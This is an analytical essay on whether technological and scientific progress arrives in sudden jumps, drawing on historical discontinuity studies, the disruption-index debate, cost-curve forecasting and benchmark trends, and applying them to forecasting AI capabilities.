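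Some of these events involved no breakthrough, only somebody pushing one measure much further than anyone else had wanted to. Grace (2020) recounts in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about four decades. The Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris in the First World War, fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile. The German army accepted its small payload and poor accuracy because its purpose was to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time without being worth building.

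### Flight and missiles

Ocean liners held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew to Ireland in a converted bomber. They took about 16 hours. The liner *Mauretania* had taken 4.5 days in 1907, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Liner Transatlantic Crossing Times, 1833*.

Aeroplanes had become faster gradually. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes couldn't compete for the record until they had a range of about 1,600 miles. By then engineers had been making them faster for sixteen years, and the record reflected all of that improvement at once. This is an example of the threshold model, with range as the threshold.

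The 1919 flight raised the speed record by roughly 80 knots, which counts as 351 years of progress partly because liners had been improving so slowly. The Lockheed Constellation raised the record by 114 knots in 1945, but that counts as only 25 years because the trend by then included aeroplanes. Paying passengers had to wait until the mid-1930s for transatlantic air services and until 1945 for regular ones, which made two stops and had a flight time of about 11 hours, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*.

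Intercontinental missiles also had to pass a range threshold, and here the physics fixes the size of the jump. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so the distance determines how fast it has to go. Ignoring the air and the curvature of the Earth, a missile needs the least launch speed if it takes off at 45 degrees. To land at a distance *R*, it must then travel horizontally at

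$$v = \sqrt{gR/2}$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For 1,600 miles (about 2,600 km) the answer is roughly 3,570 metres a second, or 7,000 knots. A missile launched with less speed falls into the sea. So while aeroplanes were crossing at a few hundred knots, the first missile to cross at all was bound to beat them by thousands.

The Soviet Union first successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957. The missile cut the time for sending a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. The jump was sudden for people who were watching only aeroplane speed records, but Grace argues that an observer could plausibly have forecast it. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds, and the speed a rocket needs for intercontinental range can be calculated from a formula.

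### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as an equal weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, assuming exponential progress. On the rounded numbers above, explosives had doubled in power every 500 years, so the 11 further doublings needed to reach 4,500 would have taken about 5,600 years. With linear progress, the same increase would have taken 3 million years.

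Grace lists several features that might explain the jump. Nuclear weapons release energy from the atomic nucleus, which holds far more of it than the chemical bonds that earlier explosives broke. They also need a critical mass of material, below which the chain reaction dies out. By the time scientists understood that such weapons were possible, it was already worth developing them on a huge scale. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first nuclear weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

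AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that physicists mostly came to think nuclear weapons plausible from about 1939, and that the American government may have spent far more on them than anyone had spent on explosives before because it could see a huge jump ahead. This seems more convincing than the view that the spending caused the jump, because spending a thousandth as much would not have produced a proportionally weaker bomb. The material was also so scarce that engineers could not build a series of poor versions first, as inventors usually do.

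People who compare AI to nuclear weapons often have in mind a jump other than the 7,000-year jump in the power of explosives. Grace (2015) notes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that Yudkowsky's analogy is about the chain reaction inside a single pile of uranium. The jump in explosive power therefore does not support his analogy.

### A superconductor that theory had excluded

A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. In 1911 physicists discovered the first one, mercury, which superconducts below 4.2 kelvin (about −269°C). Over the next 75 years they found materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, and the record temperature rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1957 three physicists explained superconductivity with a theory now called BCS theory, after their initials. Their colleagues took it to rule out superconductivity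 above about 30 kelvin.

In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit. It surprised people because of the theory and what it was made of, but it was only 26 years ahead of the trend. The large jump came a year later, when researchers found that a similar material, YBa2Cu3O7, superconducted at over 90 kelvin.

The first ceramic upset the accepted view, but the jump in the record came from a second one. Researchers found the second in the rush to try similar compounds, which was incremental work on a year-old line of research. After that the record rose by about 5.7 kelvin a year, 14 times the old rate. Of the ten events, this one best fits Allen and Greaves's picture of science, because the field gained little by refining known materials until somebody found one that seemed impossible under the theory. But the breakthrough also made the next round of steady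 work far more productive.

Sharp changes in the rate of progress may often coincide with jumps. The rate changed sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a sign that more fast progress is coming.

Basic science rarely has such an immediate effect. From a published list, Grace estimates that the twentieth century had about 70 scientific advances as important as this one, and thinks that probably far fewer of them immediately brought a new capability. Nuclear weapons and the superconductor are the only cases where a large, robust jump is clearly linked to a recent discovery of that kind.

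### Famous advances without a jump

Penicillin is on the same list of great advances, but the researchers found no jump in its effect on syphilis. American deaths from the disease fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in broad use. Penicillin does not seem to have cured syphilis much better than the previous drug when patients took their medication, but it was far less unpleasant to take, so more people got treated. The researchers could not find good figures for that benefit, and they did not examine penicillin's effect on other infections, so they may have missed its main contribution.

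AlexNet, a neural network that won a photograph-labelling contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in error rates. That trend covered just two years of earlier contests, so it is weak evidence for or against a sudden jump. The strength of the best chess programs rose even more smoothly. Ratings from 1984 to 2018 contain no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and the largest deviation Grace mentions is a 2008 rating that was four years ahead of the trend.

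Although AlexNet was not a discontinuity, it was a breakthrough because it persuaded much of the field to take up deep learning, which went on to produce results that the older methods were not delivering. The *Great Eastern*, by contrast, was a discontinuity but not a breakthrough.

When jumps are measured in years of progress, they are also harder to achieve in a field that is already improving quickly. If a measure doubles every year, a ten-year jump requires a roughly thousandfold improvement. Before 1945, explosives doubled in power about every 500 years, so one that was 15% more powerful would have been a century ahead. The lack of long jumps in AI may therefore partly reflect how quickly AI was already improving.

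### Why the counts differ

In *Added techprior database*, Nuño Sempere (2020) tried to avoid the bias towards suspected jumps by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps. After reading about each technology, he judged that 12 of them (24%) had probably had a big jump. He guessed that a more thorough study would confirm about a third of these as large and robust, which leaves four out of 50 (8%). The other project had already investigated seven of these 12 and found large, robust jumps in three, so his guess is reasonable, though seven is a very small sample.

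He thought that the robustness test also excludes real jumps that left poor data. For example, Sempere counts Gutenberg's printing press as a big jump. Grace found that book prices fell sharply after it, but they had also fallen sharply not long before, when paper apparently replaced parchment, and the record is too short to show which fall was unusual.

Sempere also judged whole technologies, whereas the earlier project judged one measure at a time. For cars, he had in mind the speed of Henry Ford's production, which the land speed record would not show. For aluminium, he had in mind the fall in price, and for radar, the pace of development during the Second World War.

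In 2005, the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis found that technologies improve in irregular steps with flat stretches between them. In a follow-up, *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) built a model that estimates the size of each step and the wait before the next. They tested it on 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory and car batteries. When they fitted the model to the earlier years, it predicted the most recent five better than smooth curves such as Moore's law did.

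This is consistent with large jumps being rare, because Sood and colleagues count any improvement in the best product on sale as a step, however small. If car batteries don't improve for five years and then make five years' worth of normal progress at once, Sood and colleagues record a step, while AI Impacts subtracts the wait and records no jump. Sood and colleagues also found that technologies with long waits tend to have large steps, as one would expect if many steps are just catching up. In markets with more competing technologies, the steps were smaller but the waits were longer, which partly supports Christiano's view that heavy competition makes progress smoother.

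Whether an event counts as a sudden jump can depend on the measure and on the trend used for comparison. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. A short message arrived more than a week sooner than by ship, but the ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were a vast improvement in explosive power per kilogram, but the limited evidence available, which is weak, shows no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. The size of the steamship *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, a curve that keeps steepening towards infinity at a fixed date. The hyperbola fits the earlier growth of naval ships better.

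Across the whole set, jumps were most common in product features that are desirable but not the main purpose of the work, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, including small and doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers a plausible explanation. People search hard for improvements in what they care about most, and they usually find many small ones. Neglected measures leave more room for somebody to do something extreme.

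### Applying the base rate to AI

Four of the ten events are faster ways of getting a message, a person or a weapon across the same ocean, and several of the others are very large objects. Rates drawn from such a collection, whether 32% or 0.1% a year, seem to be poor estimates of the probability of a jump in AI. Sempere started from a broader sample and estimated a chance of about 10% that a technology ever has a large, robust jump. He raised this to about 30% for AI, partly because of GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, but admitted that he had no principled way of making the adjustment.

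The historical counts are still useful against extreme positions. Anyone who is nearly certain that AI will jump by a century's worth of progress needs a specific reason, because most trends never did that, even among those chosen because a jump was suspected. But ten clear examples are too many for anyone to call such a jump impossible. The pattern in product features also suggests that jumps will be more common in scores on narrow tests than in the overall economic value of AI. The two AI trends in the study had no jumps, but two are too few to show that AI progresses more smoothly than other technologies.

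The counts give little support to the claim that human-level AI is far off. On average, about 86% of the progress in these trends came outside the large, robust jumps, so a field can advance very far without one. A smooth trend can also depend on new ideas, as it did with vacuum tubes and their successors. Similarly, total bandwidth across the Atlantic showed no jump when engineers replaced copper cables with optical fibre.

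One critic of this kind of research objects that almost any event looks continuous with enough hindsight and enough measures to choose from. Coronavirus cases, for example, rose along a smooth curve in early 2020, yet most of the world was unprepared. This is a good objection if the aim is to predict how surprised people will be.

The mechanisms are more useful to a forecaster than the overall rate. A forecaster could have worked out the size of the missile's jump beforehand from the distance across the Atlantic. Another critic similarly argues that measurements of atomic masses, which show how much energy a nucleus can release, were a far better guide to the bomb's power than a thousand years of data on explosives. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting how much more capable a system would become if they found a missing algorithm. They can look for thresholds and for neglected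 methods that are improving quickly, but they cannot yet calculate how big a jump to expect.

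## Studies of how scientific discoveries arrive

A record of ship sizes or superconducting temperatures can show a jump, but many discoveries change what a field believes without affecting any such record. To study these, some researchers compare the histories of famous discoveries or count how often several people make the same one at about the same time. Others measure how much research an advance requires, or how later papers cite it. Much of this work is part of an old dispute over whether science mainly accumulates knowledge or repeatedly breaks with its past.

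### Kuhn's account

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, made the best-known case that science sometimes breaks with its past. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009), Kuhn thought that a field matures when a few solved problems become models for later research and so form a paradigm. In what he called normal science, researchers then solve puzzles that the paradigm defines and that they expect to have solutions. This detailed work inevitably turns up anomalies, or results that don't fit the paradigm. If the best researchers keep failing to resolve them, the field loses confidence in the paradigm and enters a crisis, in which people seriously consider alternatives. If one alternative wins over enough leading researchers, it replaces the old paradigm and normal science resumes.

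Allen and Greaves's picture of new paradigms sweeping through a science resembles Kuhn's. But Kuhn gives only limited support to the claim that steady progress is not enough to produce breakthroughs. He thought normal science resists novelty but is still the fastest way to reach it, because only detailed work exposes the anomalies. He admitted that he could not explain how scientists get from a crisis to a new idea, so his model cannot predict how long a crisis will last.

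Many historians think the breaks look much less sharp up close. Ordinary work can set off a revolution that people recognise only years later. Few people paid attention to Copernicus's work for half a century. Physicists usually date quantum theory from Max Planck's 1900 formula for the radiation of hot bodies, but Planck was not trying to overturn anything. Kuhn himself later dated the start of that revolution to Einstein and Ehrenfest in 1905.

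The philosopher Brad Wray replies that a revolution need not be quick, as long as it changes the field thoroughly. By 1990 Kuhn had come to a similar view. He compared most revolutions to the formation of a new species, in which a group of specialists splits off at no exact date and leaves the rest of the field largely intact. If he was right, human-level AI could require a new paradigm that arrives at no identifiable moment.

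### Comparing famous discoveries

*Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts* (Krauss, 2024) tested Kuhn's account against more than 750 major discoveries, including all those that won Nobel Prizes. Scientists have since abandoned only seven or eight of them, about 1%. Krauss also found no major field or method (such as chromatography) that scientists have dropped completely. He concludes that science is cumulative.

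Krauss's figures show how long discoveries last, not how suddenly they came. The superconductor of 1987 was a large jump, and physicists have not abandoned it. Prize committees also tend to honour results that have already survived some testing, so the sample favours durable ones. Few scientific ideas would fail his test, because few are ever abandoned completely. Engineers used Newton's mechanics to send people to the moon half a century after Einstein had shown its limits. His evidence does count against the idea that a new paradigm makes earlier work worthless.

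In *Revolutionary Science*, the microbiologists Casadevall and Fang (2016) listed 25 scientific revolutions, each of which launched a new field and greatly influenced others, and found no common structure. The discoveries of viruses and prions fit Kuhn's sequence of anomaly and crisis, but the discovery of DNA's structure does not. Watson, Crick and their rivals were trying to fit known chemical facts to X-ray data, which is the kind of puzzle Kuhn called normal science, and nobody thought genetics was in crisis. Casadevall and Fang consider it virtually certain that another group would have found the double helix if Watson and Crick had not.

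Their account of PCR, a method for copying DNA, resembles the model of a machine with a missing part. Other scientists had published the basic idea more than a decade before Kary Mullis received credit for it. The method also needed an enzyme that survives high temperatures, and biologists first had to isolate a heat-loving microbe that makes one. Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, but nobody could explain how continents move until new technology revealed that the sea floor spreads half a century later.

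In both cases somebody had the idea early, but the field lacked a material or a measurement. Casadevall and Fang class 17 of their 25 revolutions as purely experimental and only five as purely conceptual. Their classification is loose (they count the computer as experimental), but it suggests that critics of AI forecasts may overemphasize missing ideas.

They estimate that 14 of the revolutions affected other fields within ten years, but that depends on which year one counts from. Their figure of ten years for continental drift makes sense only if one counts from the 1960s.

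Casadevall and Fang chose their own examples, so the mix may not be typical. But *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026) reports similar findings from a study by Wuestman and colleagues (2020), in which most breakthroughs answered a question scientists were already asking and agreed with the existing literature. The ecologists interviewed by Gravem and colleagues also began most of their transformative work with incremental goals.

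### Simultaneous discovery

Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in which people made the same discovery independently. According to *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014), the sociologist Robert Merton proposed in 1961 that every scientific discovery could potentially be made independently by more than one person, and that discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need a special explanation. He thought many of these would have been made again if another researcher had not read the first paper and stopped working on the problem.

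Such coincidences suggest that accumulated knowledge makes a discovery likely. Suppose each of 1,000 researchers has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of making a particular discovery. The average wait is then 100 years. Once somebody succeeds, the chance that a second person independently does so within two years is 2%. Now suppose better instruments and theories raise each person's chance to 1 in 1,000. The average wait falls to one year, and the chance of a second discoverer within two years rises to 86%. So when two people independently make a discovery at almost the same time, it had probably become easy, and the loss of either person would have delayed it only briefly.

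But Ogburn, Thomas and Merton collected multiples on purpose. Their lists can't show what share of all discoveries are multiples, and no list can include the discoveries that everybody missed. The random-arrival model gives a rough idea of how many there might be. Suppose that over some period each possible discovery has an average of $\mu$ independent discoverers. The chance that it has exactly *n* is

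$$P(n) = \frac{\mu^n e^{-\mu}}{n!}$$

so the ratio of triple discoveries to double ones is $\mu/3$. Merton's collection of 264 multiples had 179 doubles and 51 triples, which makes $\mu$ about 0.85. With that average, 21% of possible discoveries have two or more discoverers, 36% have one, and 43% have none. The data that make discovery look inevitable are therefore compatible with a world in which scientists miss more than four discoveries in ten, at least for a time.

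Merton found more cases with four or more discoverers than the formula predicts, probably because some discoveries were much riper than others. The count also depends on what one regards as the *same* discovery, and historians disagree about this even for standard examples such as the conservation of energy.

Simultaneous discoveries are also of little use for estimating how long it will take for a discovery to become easy. Several astronomers independently observed sunspots around 1611, shortly after the invention of the telescope. The timing of their observations shows how quickly people used the new instrument, but it would not have helped anyone in 1550 predict when the telescope would be invented.

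### The rising cost of progress

The complexity brake implies that each advance takes more work than the last. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate of some useful quantity divided by the number of researchers working to improve it. The density of computer chips kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips therefore halved roughly every ten years. They estimated that research productivity across the American economy halves every 13 years. *科学"大减速"* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, repeats the chip figure and adds that each billion dollars of pharmaceutical research yields fewer and fewer new drugs.

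This is much better evidence for the brake than Allen and Greaves offered. But growth in chip density did not slow over those decades, because the industry hired enough people to offset the rising difficulty. Rising difficulty delays a result only if it grows faster than the effort put into research.

The measured decline in research productivity also depends on the unit of progress. Twenty doublings multiply the number of transistors on a chip by about a million, so productivity rose enormously if it is measured as transistors added per researcher rather than percentage growth per researcher. Economists use percentage growth because they want to know whether living standards can keep rising at the same rate, but it may not suit human-level AI, which is a fixed goal that researchers have to reach only once.

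Alexander's estimate of a 53% chance of a new AI paradigm within three years assumed that ideas get no harder to find. If they get harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues measured for chips, the chance falls to about 45%. Difficulty would have to grow more than three times as fast as it did for chips to bring the chance back to 25%. Nobody knows whether new paradigms in AI follow the same rule as smaller transistors, so this calculation only illustrates how fast difficulty would have to grow to change the estimate much.

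### The disruption index

Few sciences have a measure of progress as convenient as chip density. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk therefore used citations in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), a study of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They assumed that when a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors will cite it without citing the work it drew on. Their disruption index, also called the CD index, is

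$$D = \frac{i - j}{i + j + k}$$

where *i* is the number of later papers that cite only the work in question, *j* the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and *k* the number that cite only its references. If six later papers cite only the work, three cite it with its references, and one cites only its references, the index is (6 − 3)/(6 + 3 + 1) = 0.3. The highest possible score is 1, for work that completely displaces its sources, and the lowest is −1, for work that people always cite alongside them. Park and colleagues counted citations from the first five years after publication.

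The average fell by around 90% between 1945 and 2010, according to the summary in *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026). The Oxford Scientist, a student magazine, reports that Park and colleagues rejected the explanation that scientists had already picked the "low-hanging fruits". They partly blamed researchers' use of narrower slices of existing knowledge. This explanation is related to the complexity brake, because people who must specialise more will probably read more narrowly.

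### The dispute over missing references

If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so *j* and *k* are both zero and a single citation gives the paper the index's maximum score of 1. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues argued that such records caused the reported decline. The averages in the 2023 article included 972,161 papers with the maximum score, but a bug in the plotting software had dropped them from a chart of the scores. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, the decline almost disappeared. Removing the equivalent patents made the decline for patents much smaller.

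They also checked the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents that had top scores and no recorded references. Of these, 93 papers and 98 patents did cite earlier work, but the databases had not recorded those citations. Newer records are more complete, which lowers the average score over time. For example, suppose properly recorded papers always average 0.02, while the share of papers with falsely perfect scores drops from 30% to 5%. The overall average then falls from 0.31 to 0.07, or by 78%, without any change in the science.

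Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that their critics had used a much worse database. Their own 2023 study relied mainly on Web of Science, a commercial database whose licence prevented them from sharing all the data, so Holst and colleagues checked papers in the open database SciSciNet. Park and colleagues matched about four-fifths of those records to a more detailed source and found that 20% of the matched records were not research, including editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides. Of the 100 papers the critics checked by hand, 48 were also in Web of Science, which had the references for 45 of them. Some important papers, such as Dennis Gabor's on the invention of holography, really do cite nothing, so leaving out every paper without references also removes real breakthroughs.

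Park and colleagues then applied their critics' statistical model, which treats papers without references separately, to the Web of Science data. The index still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, close to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and an average Nobel-winning paper (0.131).

They stress that this fall is statistically significant, but with 22 million papers almost any trend would be, so its size is more informative. In the 2023 article, the average for the physical sciences fell by 0.36, more than four times as much. The comparison is rough because the model also adjusts for changes in how scientists cite. Still, it suggests that missing references and changing citation habits explain most of the original fall, and that a smaller decline remains.

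*Nature* published both the critique and a reply on 12 August 2026. The critique's title now says only that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline, though VUB, the Brussels university where most of the critics work, maintains that correcting the errors removes almost all of it. INSEAD, Park's business school, says the decline is still large. Curry and Waltman, who study research systems, don't think the exchange has settled the dispute. They point out that open data would have made it much easier for each side to check the other's work.

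Longer reference lists also distort the index. As papers cite more earlier work, more later papers share at least one reference with them, which increases *k*. If *k* in the worked example rises from 1 to 21, the index drops from 0.3 to 0.1, even though citations to the paper itself haven't changed. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, adjusted for this and found no meaningful decline in the index between 1995 and 2015.

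Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, object that the steepest fall came before 1990. Most of the 105 studies they compiled report a decline, including some that don't use citation data. One analysed the text of American patents and found that by 2010 their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak. Others found that disruption had declined in cars, mobile phones, Japanese woodblock prints and Brazilian forró music.

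Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote this inventory and found the studies by searching for papers that cite four earlier works, two of them by members of the team. Many of the studies also use the same index on overlapping data, so together they amount to far fewer than 105 independent tests. The evidence from patent texts is harder to dismiss. The results for prints and phones may have a simpler explanation, which is that the earliest items in any collection tend to look original because they have few recorded predecessors.

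### What the index measures

Larrègue and Gingras doubt that the index measures innovation. A paper with only three later citations can score 0.33, well above the Nobel average, if two of the citing papers cite it without its references and the third cites both. They also calculated the share of papers with positive scores in each country, using data from a 2026 study in *Science* that found that scientists produce less disruptive work as they age. Iraq came first with 57.5% and Nigeria second with 56%, while China had 26.9%. They suggest that the index may reflect the referencing habits of small or poorly funded research systems. The blog post *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) describes similar doubts about the index in the social sciences from Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors, who attribute high scores there mostly to relabelled ideas, missing citations and subfields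 whose researchers ignore each other's work.

The index can also hide simultaneous discoveries. When two papers report the same breakthrough and one cites the other, each paper that cites both adds to *j* for the later one and lowers its score. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports numerous such cases. The higher average for Nobel-winning papers suggests that the index measures something real, but a single paper's score means little.

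A study from October 2026 tried to separate lasting disruption from the short-lived kind, using more than 11 million papers by about 206,000 scientists with careers of over 40 years, as Wang (2026) reports in *资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”*, a Chinese news article. The chance of publishing a highly disruptive paper fell as careers went on. But the chance of publishing one that later work did not displace rose from about 1% to 2.2%, and scientists who did so had usually published a lot already. This fits the view that breakthroughs grow out of accumulated work, but there are other explanations. Senior scientists attract more citations and funding, which may keep their papers prominent, and young scientists with a disruptive idea sometimes invite a senior colleague to be a co-author.

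For forecasting, the number of breakthroughs matters more than the average score, which can fall just because journals publish more ordinary papers. In one study in the inventory, covering 41 million papers, the share with positive scores fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. If the index is roughly right, breakthroughs have kept coming at a steady rate while the effort behind each one has grown. This would count against both the argument by critics of AI forecasts that breakthroughs are becoming rarer and their opponents' assumption that more research will bring more of them.

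Averages for all of science may also be a poor guide to AI. Wu and colleagues note that young and fast-changing fields are often exceptions to the decline. Their inventory includes one study in which AI papers became more disruptive after 2014 and another in which AI patents became less disruptive over the past two decades. Both findings may be correct, because papers and patents record different kinds of work. AI researchers could have been replacing old methods while companies mostly patented refinements.

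## Trend forecasting and the record of progress in AI

Forecasters can extend a trend without knowing which inventions will keep it going. In 1990, someone could predict that computing would get cheaper because it had done so for decades, without knowing how engineers would achieve it. Forecasters who use this method treat a breakthrough as part of the ordinary variation in a series. How well the method suits AI depends on how regularly breakthroughs have come and how much of past progress they explain.

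### Extrapolating a cost curve

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far people can trust such forecasts. They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost, *y*, changes each year by a fixed amount $\mu$, called the drift, plus a random shock *n*:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \mu + n$$

The shocks have a standard deviation of *K*. A drift of −0.1 means the cost falls by about 10% a year. In this model, an invention that makes production cheaper is a favourable shock. Its effect lasts because the next year starts from the new cost rather than the old trend line.

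A forecaster estimates the drift from the last *m* years of data and projects it *t* years ahead. The variance of the error in the logarithm is then about

$$K^2\left(t + \frac{t^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from the shocks that add up during the forecast. The second comes from the error in the estimated drift, which the forecaster repeats every year. With *K* = 0.1, ten years of data and a forecast ten years ahead, the variance is 0.01 × (10 + 10) = 0.2. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.45, or a factor of about 1.6 in the cost itself. If the forecaster expects the cost to fall to 37% of today's, it has roughly a two-in-three chance of ending up between 24% and 58%.

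Farmer and Lafond tested this on the past costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to Japanese beer. From each past date, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only the previous few years of data, making over 6,000 forecasts in all. The errors grew about as the formula predicts as the forecasts reached further ahead. However, the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Allowing for this raises the standard error in the example from a factor of 1.6 to about 1.8.

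Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. DNA sequencing, the fastest in the set, had a drift of −0.84 and a *K* of 0.83, so the same ten-year forecast would have a standard error of a factor of about 40, compared with 1.6 in the first example. At DNA sequencing's pace, a factor of 40 is 4.4 years of progress. In the first example, with a drift of −0.1, a factor of 1.6 is 4.5 years, so forecasts of dates are about equally uncertain for the two technologies.

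The tests make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies would improve. There are also signs that progress was slower than predicted in forecasts more than about 11 years ahead. The model has no term for a lasting change in the drift, so it fails if a technology reaches a physical limit or a new method permanently speeds up its progress. Switching to Wright's law, which ties cost to the total amount produced so far, doesn't help much. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the two methods usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

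A bigger obstacle for AI is that all 53 series are costs of things people could already make. Nobody sells human-level AI, so forecasters have to extrapolate some other measure and decide what level of it would count as human.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test makes a poor long-run measure of AI, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so models that took different tests can be compared on one scale. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

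| Model | Release | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | none (sets the scale) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 | 132.2 to 139.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | none (sets the scale) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

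OpenAI's o1-preview was one of the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, using a program that rewards the model when it gets a maths or coding problem right, so reasoning that leads to right answers becomes more common.

Reasoning training is the recent advance in AI most likely to show up as a jump. Scores on Epoch's index rose by 3.0 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three months later, o1-preview scored 5.8 points higher, a discontinuity that put it about 1.7 years ahead of the trend. (An earlier edition of Epoch's table has 125.8 for GPT-4 and 135.9 for o1-preview, which gives a trend of 3.3 points a year and a jump of about a year and a half.) Three months after that, o1 scored another 6.9 points higher, a further jump of two years at the old rate. Under AI Impacts' rule, two jumps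 in a row mean that a new and faster trend has begun. This fits Epoch's figures, in which the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

The size of the jump depends heavily on the earlier trend, which is short and starts from GPT-4, a model far ahead of others at the time. The best rival in Epoch AI's table from the first half of 2023, Google's PaLM 2, scored only 114.7. When Epoch extended the index back to December 2021, it found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year up to April 2024. On that trend, o1-preview arrived only about six months early, though Epoch warns that the data from before 2023 are very uncertain.

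No comparable jump has occurred since. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Epoch gives it a score of 167. That score is about three months ahead of a line that starts at o1-preview and rises 14 points a year.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tests whether AI capabilities have really begun to improve faster. It fits eight kinds of curve to the early part of four data series and compares how well each predicts the later part. On three of the four, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact growth rate remains unclear.

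The fourth series, a coding test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies have not trained their models for such conditions. The three series that sped up consist mostly of maths and programming problems, whose answers a computer can check, as reasoning training usually requires. This breakthrough therefore appears in AI's record as a small jump followed by a steeper slope, perhaps only in some subjects.

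### A jump on a single test

Scores on a single test can move far more abruptly. In ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, an AI system must work out how to succeed in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. People can solve all of them. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 0.5% for the best AI model at the time of release. The March scores alone gave forecasters no trend to extend, but the foundation later reported 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 63% for GPT-6 Astra in early September.

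That model from March, Claude Opus 4.6, scores 155.0 on Epoch's index, so Astra is 12 points higher, or less than a year's progress. The two records may be compatible. In its maths index, Epoch takes the chance that a model answers a question correctly to be

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. If *a* is 0.5 and ability rises steadily by 14 points a year, the chance of success climbs from 10% to 90% in under eight months. If all the tasks in a test are about equally hard, the whole score will climb that fast.

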